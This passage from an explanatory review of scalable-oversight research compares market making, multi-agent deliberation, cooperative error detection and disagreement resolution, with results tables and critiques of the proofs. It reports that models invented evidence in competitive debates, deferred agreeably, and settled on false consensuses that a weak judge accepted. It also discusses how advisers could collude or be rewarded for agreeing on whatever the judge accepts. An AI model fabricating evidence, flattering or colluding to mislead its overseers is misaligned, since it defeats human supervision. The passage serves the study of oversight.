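| Qwen (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Individual results varied a lot around the averages. Llama 70B improved by 17.0 points on misconceptions, and Qwen 14B by 20.1 points on justice. But accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, including four of the five sets for each of the two open-weight GPT models. Medium-sized models gained the most, and the researchers suggested that larger ones had less room to improve.

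The gains on misconceptions are mildly encouraging, because these questions are designed to attract popular wrong answers and a persuasive trader could have made M's answers worse. However, M had several attempts at each question, and a model might also improve by reconsidering its answer without a trader. The stopping rule is also loose, because it counts probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.6 as settled even though the first favours one answer and the other two favour the opposite.

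The experiment also omits the features that make market making a method of oversight. M reported its own belief instead of predicting someone else's, and nobody trained either model. The trader was a copy of M, so it had no advantage in knowledge or ability that it could use to mislead M. The researchers assumed both would act in good faith and said they hadn't explored how deception affects the method.

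They also reported that market making was up to 8 percent more accurate than debate, although debate improved more from its own starting point in some configurations. Part of market making's lead may therefore come from better first answers. This comparison doesn't address Shah's objection about questions too large for the human to check.

His coin example would be an easy way to test the objection. An experimenter could train both models on a case with 1,000 coins, 520 heads and room to show ten coins, then see whether M settles near 520, settles near 500, or keeps changing. Repeating the experiment with the halving rule would show whether M can learn the smaller counts reliably enough for the human to trust them.

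## Can cooperating debaters help a weak judge?

Market making and ordinary debate both reward a model for changing someone's mind. Some researchers have instead asked models to work together, so that each can admit when the other is right. This could spare a weak judge from choosing between two skilful advocates. But cooperation also removes each model's reason to expose the other's mistakes, which is why Irving and colleagues rejected a shared reward.

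### Discussion without a judge

Researchers also use the word "debate" for an activity with no judge, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own until they agree. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) uses the clearer name "multi-agent deliberation".

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) tested an early version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They gave copies of ChatGPT the same question, showed each copy the others' answers, and asked for an updated answer. In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered that there were 225 gems in total, and the other correctly answered 595. Given both answers, the first copy changed its answer to 560, then to 595 a round later.

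Three copies of a model that discussed arithmetic problems for two rounds answered 81.8 percent correctly, compared with 67.0 percent for a single copy and 69.0 percent for a majority vote among copies that didn't talk. The gain on school mathematics was smaller. One copy scored 77.0 percent, a majority vote scored 81.0 percent, and copies that discussed the problems scored 85.0 percent. Sometimes the group found the right answer even though every copy had started with a wrong one.

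Du and colleagues also noticed that the models were rather agreeable, perhaps because developers had trained them to follow instructions and please people. Prompts that made the copies more stubborn led to longer discussions and better answers.

These discussions can improve an answer, but they give a supervisor little help in checking it. If all the copies share a false belief, they will agree on it. A model with the right answer may also abandon it to agree with the others, as Carro and colleagues found when they asked juries of models to reach a consensus.

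### Looking for errors together

Debaters can also cooperate in front of a judge. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested this on the task of finding errors in another model's work. They released the first version in October 2025 as *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*.

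Their main test used 420 responses written by GPT-4, of which about 62 percent contained an error. GPT-4 had written math problems that had to meet a list of requirements, checked claims against evidence, or decided whether factual questions could be answered. Different models tended to miss different errors. If a judge could always side with whichever of two models was right, pairing them would remove between 18 and 77 percent of the better model's mistakes.

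The cooperative protocol works as follows:

1. Two models separately decide whether the response contains an error. If they agree, the procedure accepts their verdict.
2. If they disagree, each defends its own verdict, but with instructions to seek the truth together.
3. In every turn, each model proposes two to four tests that could settle the matter and applies them to both verdicts. It also acknowledges the other model's strongest point, names one way its own argument could fail, and states its confidence.
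4. The models quote the requirements, and software checks that the quotations are exact.
5. A judge reads the discussion and decides.

Chen and colleagues compared this with competitive debate, in which each model tries to persuade the judge, and with a discussion like Du's that aims for consensus. Their main measure, F2, combines the share of real errors that the judge finds with the share of reported errors that are real, giving more weight to the first. The table shows averages over ten runs. When a protocol needed a judge, the first model in each pair also served as the judge.

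| Models | Better model alone | Competitive debate | Consensus discussion | Cooperative protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

The cooperative protocol beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points. Its advantage over the better model alone was at most 2.6 points, and GPT-4o-mini did better alone than with Mistral Small. The researchers found invented evidence and overconfident claims in the competitive debates. In the consensus discussions, the models mostly repeated each other.

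The F2 scores are hard to interpret because so many of the responses contained errors. A judge that reported an error in every response would score about 89, higher than any score in the table. Some of the cooperative protocol's advantage may therefore come from making the judge more likely to report errors, not better at telling good responses from bad ones. A judge that always reported an error would score low on macro-F1, the measure Elasky and colleagues used.

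Other results are less open to this objection. An independent rater examined the claims that models made when they disagreed. The rater found that cooperative discussions had the largest share of supported claims and competitive ones had the largest share of contradicted claims. On school mathematics problems, which the researchers scored by plain accuracy, cooperation did about as well as one model working alone (90.6 and 90.8 percent with the largest number of model calls), while competitive debate scored 56.4 percent.

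Only a small follow-up experiment had a judge weaker than both debaters. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini argued before Mistral 7B, and the average F2 was 74.4 when they cooperated and 53.2 when they competed. One copy of GPT-4o-mini working alone scored 82.2, so neither protocol was worth using in this case. Chen and colleagues concluded that the debaters need to be different models.

They also gave a theoretical argument against competition. If the judge ignores everything the debaters say, the debaters gain nothing by being informative, and if their statements are uninformative, the judge is right to ignore them. This is a Nash equilibrium, so opposed rewards alone don't guarantee that debate will help. The researchers accepted that debates can reach better equilibria, as in the experiments by Khan and colleagues.

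The proof that cooperation does at least as well as competition is less persuasive, because it compares the worst equilibrium of the competitive game with the best equilibrium of the cooperative one. It also assumes that each cooperating model is rewarded for how much information its message gives about the correct answer, which a developer can't calculate without knowing that answer. In the experiments, the models received no reward, only different instructions.

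### The disagreement resolution protocol

The most developed cooperative protocol for a weak judge is disagreement resolution, from *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It borrows from human mediation, in which a third party helps people settle a dispute themselves, and from Double Crux, a technique for finding the point on which two people's disagreement depends. This crux might be a premise, a step in the reasoning or a smaller question.

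The protocol has six steps:

1. Two AI advisers answer a question separately and explain their reasoning. The protocol continues only if their answers differ.
2. Each adviser reads the other's reasoning and lists every conflict between the two.
3. For each conflict, the adviser says which side has the stronger argument, or calls it a tie.
4. The adviser keeps its answer or adopts the other's, gives updated reasons, and reports low, medium or high confidence.
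5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the advisers agree or have had five turns.
6. The judge receives both advisers' final answers and reasons, and chooses an answer. It may reject an answer that both advisers support.

If exactly one adviser starts with the right answer, the discussion can end in three ways. Both advisers may settle on the right answer, which Jiang and colleagues call truth consensus. Both may settle on the wrong answer, which is called an agreement trap. Or they may still disagree after the last turn, which is called disagreement collapse. The judge then has to choose between them, as in an ordinary debate.

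Ideally, the advisers do most of the difficult reasoning. A judge who can't follow two long technical arguments may still be able to check a single disputed step. If the advisers resolve that step themselves, the judge only has to confirm the result.

### One puzzle, three turns

One example is a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. The task is to pick the correct intermediate result from five numbers. The answer is 3/7, because 3 + 3/7 = 24/7, and multiplying this by 7 gives 24.

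GPT-4o first answered 6 because 3 + 3 = 6, although the only way it found to make 24 was 3 × 7 + 3. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7 and gave the full solution. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had chosen 6 when working alone.

| Turn | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 3/7 |
| 1 | 3/7 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3/7 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 3/7 |

In the first turn, each adviser adopted the other's answer. GPT-4o accepted that the fraction worked, while Claude decided its own solution was too complicated and that 6 was probably the intended answer. In the second turn, both changed back, and GPT-4o reported high confidence in 6, which was wrong.

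The deciding question was whether a solution has to use all four numbers. In the third turn, Claude pointed out that 3 × 7 + 3 leaves out a 7. GPT-4o had meanwhile returned to 3/7, so the discussion ended, and the judge accepted their answer.

The discussion reached the right answer partly by luck. If GPT-4o had kept its answer in the first turn while Claude switched, both would have said 6, and the protocol would have stopped on a wrong answer before either had mentioned the missing 7. In an ordinary debate on the same puzzle, Claude had to keep defending 3/7. It explained the flaw in GPT-4o's solution in the fourth round, and the judge chose correctly.

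### Why a weak judge might do better

Jiang and colleagues give a proof that disagreement resolution beats debate when the judge is weak and the advisers are well calibrated. In debate, the debaters can't change their answers, so the judge always has to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues assume that a judge with no ability of its own chooses at random, so it is right about 50 percent of the time. They also assume that a judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the advisers agree. Disagreement resolution therefore does better if the advisers agree on the right answer often enough.

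The proof uses the Brier score, β, to estimate how often they will. This is the average squared difference between an adviser's confidence in its answer and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). An adviser with 90 percent confidence scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, so lower scores are better.

Suppose an adviser never gives an answer that it considers less likely than not. Its confidence is then at least 0.5, so each wrong answer has a squared error of at least 0.25. If its average squared error is β, the chance that it is wrong is at most 4β. The chance that at least one of two such advisers is wrong is at most 8β, so a judge who follows their agreement is right at least 1 − 8β of the time. If β is 0.01 for both advisers, the judge is right at least 92 percent of the time.

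The proof needs a correction, because it holds only if confidence means the probability that an adviser gives to its own answer, as it did in the experiments. The paper instead defines confidence as the probability that the adviser gives to the correct answer, whatever its own answer is. Under that definition, an adviser who is certain of a wrong answer gives the correct one a probability of 0 and doesn't choose it, so it gets a perfect score of 0.

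The proof also requires advisers to be more than "well calibrated." An adviser that claims 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, but its Brier score is 0.24, which is too high for the proof to guarantee anything. To get a very low score, an adviser must be confident and almost always right. Under the theorem, then, a weak judge should trust two advisers that nearly always end up with the right answer. A supervisor would need some other way to find out whether its advisers are that accurate.

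The guarantee doesn't apply to the experiments either. It exceeds 50 percent only if β is below 1/16, or 0.0625. The researchers converted low, medium and high confidence into probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so even an adviser who was always right and always highly confident would have scored exactly 0.0625. Measured scores for different kinds of moves ranged from 0.068 to 0.549.

### The test on 620 questions

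Jiang and colleagues tested the protocol on multiple-choice questions from three sets: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines), and Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult questions on many subjects). They kept 620 questions on which exactly one of two advisers was right. One pair of advisers was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. All these models are older than today's, so the scores are useful for comparing the protocols but not for estimating what current models can do.

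The researchers also tested double consultancy, in which two separate advisers each wrote five turns. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the judges and question sets.

| Advisers | Judge alone | Two separate advisers | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better adviser alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
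| Average | 19.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The largest gain was 27.5 points. Debate did no better here than choosing between the advisers at random, which would have been right half the time.

The advantage of disagreement resolution over separate advice depended on the advisers. With GPT-4o and Claude, judges did better when the two didn't talk, mainly because of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, on which judges scored 57 to 58 percent with separate advice and 38 to 39 percent after disagreement resolution. Jiang and colleagues suggested that a long exchange may be harder to follow than separate arguments. But the judge hardly ever had to settle these disputes, because the advisers had nearly always agreed by the end, often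 on the wrong answer.

Stronger judges did better with debate than with disagreement resolution. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, the researchers added GPT-4 as a judge and sorted the judges into three groups by how well they did alone. The weakest group did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, while the two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. The researchers thought stronger judges could learn something from the conflict between debaters. They didn't compare the groups with the other pair of advisers.

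### Is the judge just following the better adviser?

On average, the better adviser working alone was right 64.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than the judge after disagreement resolution. A developer who knew which adviser was better could have ignored the discussion and used that adviser's answers. With GLM and Kimi, however, the discussion raised accuracy by less than three percentage points.

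To test whether the weaker adviser was simply deferring to the stronger one, the researchers randomly removed questions until each adviser started with the right answer about half the time. Always following one adviser would then score about 50 percent. On this balanced sample, disagreement resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations and averaged about 59 percent across the 12, compared with 42 percent for debate. The discussions therefore tended to favour the truth, although with GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam the score was only about 35 percent.

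The advisers differed a lot in how they responded to each other. The percentages below come from Jiang and colleagues, who counted how often each adviser kept or changed a right or wrong answer.

| Adviser | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o nearly always switched answers, and it was about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one, so the judge could learn almost nothing from its switches about who was right. Kimi was much more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, which helps explain why the pair that included it did better.

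The advisers' stated confidence wasn't a reliable warning either. When GLM abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, its Brier score was 0.549, close to the maximum of 0.5625, so it must have reported high confidence nearly every time.

The researchers also tried changing the advisers' behaviour. On 126 GPQA questions, the judge was right on 85 under the normal instructions, 86 when GPT-4o was told to seek agreement and 84 when it was told to resist agreement. Choosing the most persuasive of several draft arguments also made little difference. These results suggest that the outcome depends more on the models themselves than on how cooperative they are told to be, at least on these questions.

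### What is left for the judge to do?

The advisers reached agreement in 607 of the 619 completed discussions with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The judge's instructions allowed it to override them, but it accepted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases, or 99.7 percent. The rate was 99.5 percent for one pair and 100 percent for the other.

The judge was right on about 63 percent of these questions. So in at least a third of the discussions, the advisers must have agreed on a wrong answer that the judge then accepted, even though one of them had started with the right answer. After a false consensus like this, the judge receives two arguments for the wrong answer and none for the right one.

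Jiang and colleagues consider it an advantage that the result depends so little on the judge. Their protocol is meant for judges who can't settle the dispute, and the debate results suggest that these judges couldn't settle it. If the judge's opinion is no better than chance, a method that relies on it less may well give better answers. But a supervisor also has to notice when the advisers are wrong, and a judge who accepts everything they agree on can't do that.

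Whether this matters depends on why the advisers might be wrong. The researchers assumed that advisers follow instructions and reason in good faith. They argued that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest. This is plausible if both models are dishonest and ignore the rules, but less so if only one is. An honest adviser can be persuaded to stop objecting, whereas an honest debater must keep objecting until the end, so the judge hears the objection but may still choose wrongly.

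Both cooperative protocols also fail to address errors that the two models share from the start. Chen's procedure accepts a verdict without discussion when the models agree, and the test by Jiang and colleagues excluded questions that neither adviser answered correctly. Unlike the second debater in the 2018 game, cooperating models gain nothing by looking for a better answer.

Neither team trained its models to cooperate. Jiang and colleagues listed this as a limitation, and it is unclear what such training should reward. If advisers earned a reward whenever the judge accepted their consensus, they would learn to agree on whatever the judge would accept, and this judge accepted nearly everything. A developer could reward them for correct answers on questions with an answer key, but wouldn't know whether they would be as honest on questions without one. Chen and colleagues suggested training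 models to give informative messages, which also requires knowing the correct answers.

A developer could still have the advisers cooperate on an answer and then have a separate critic attack it. The critic would be rewarded for finding real mistakes, so the checking wouldn't end when the advisers agreed. Elasky and colleagues tested a similar arrangement of proposer and critic. Jiang and colleagues suggest, among other things, giving the judge a more active part and finding safeguards against advisers who collude. To test such safeguards, researchers would need to include questions that both advisers get wrong and an adviser who would gain from a false consensus.
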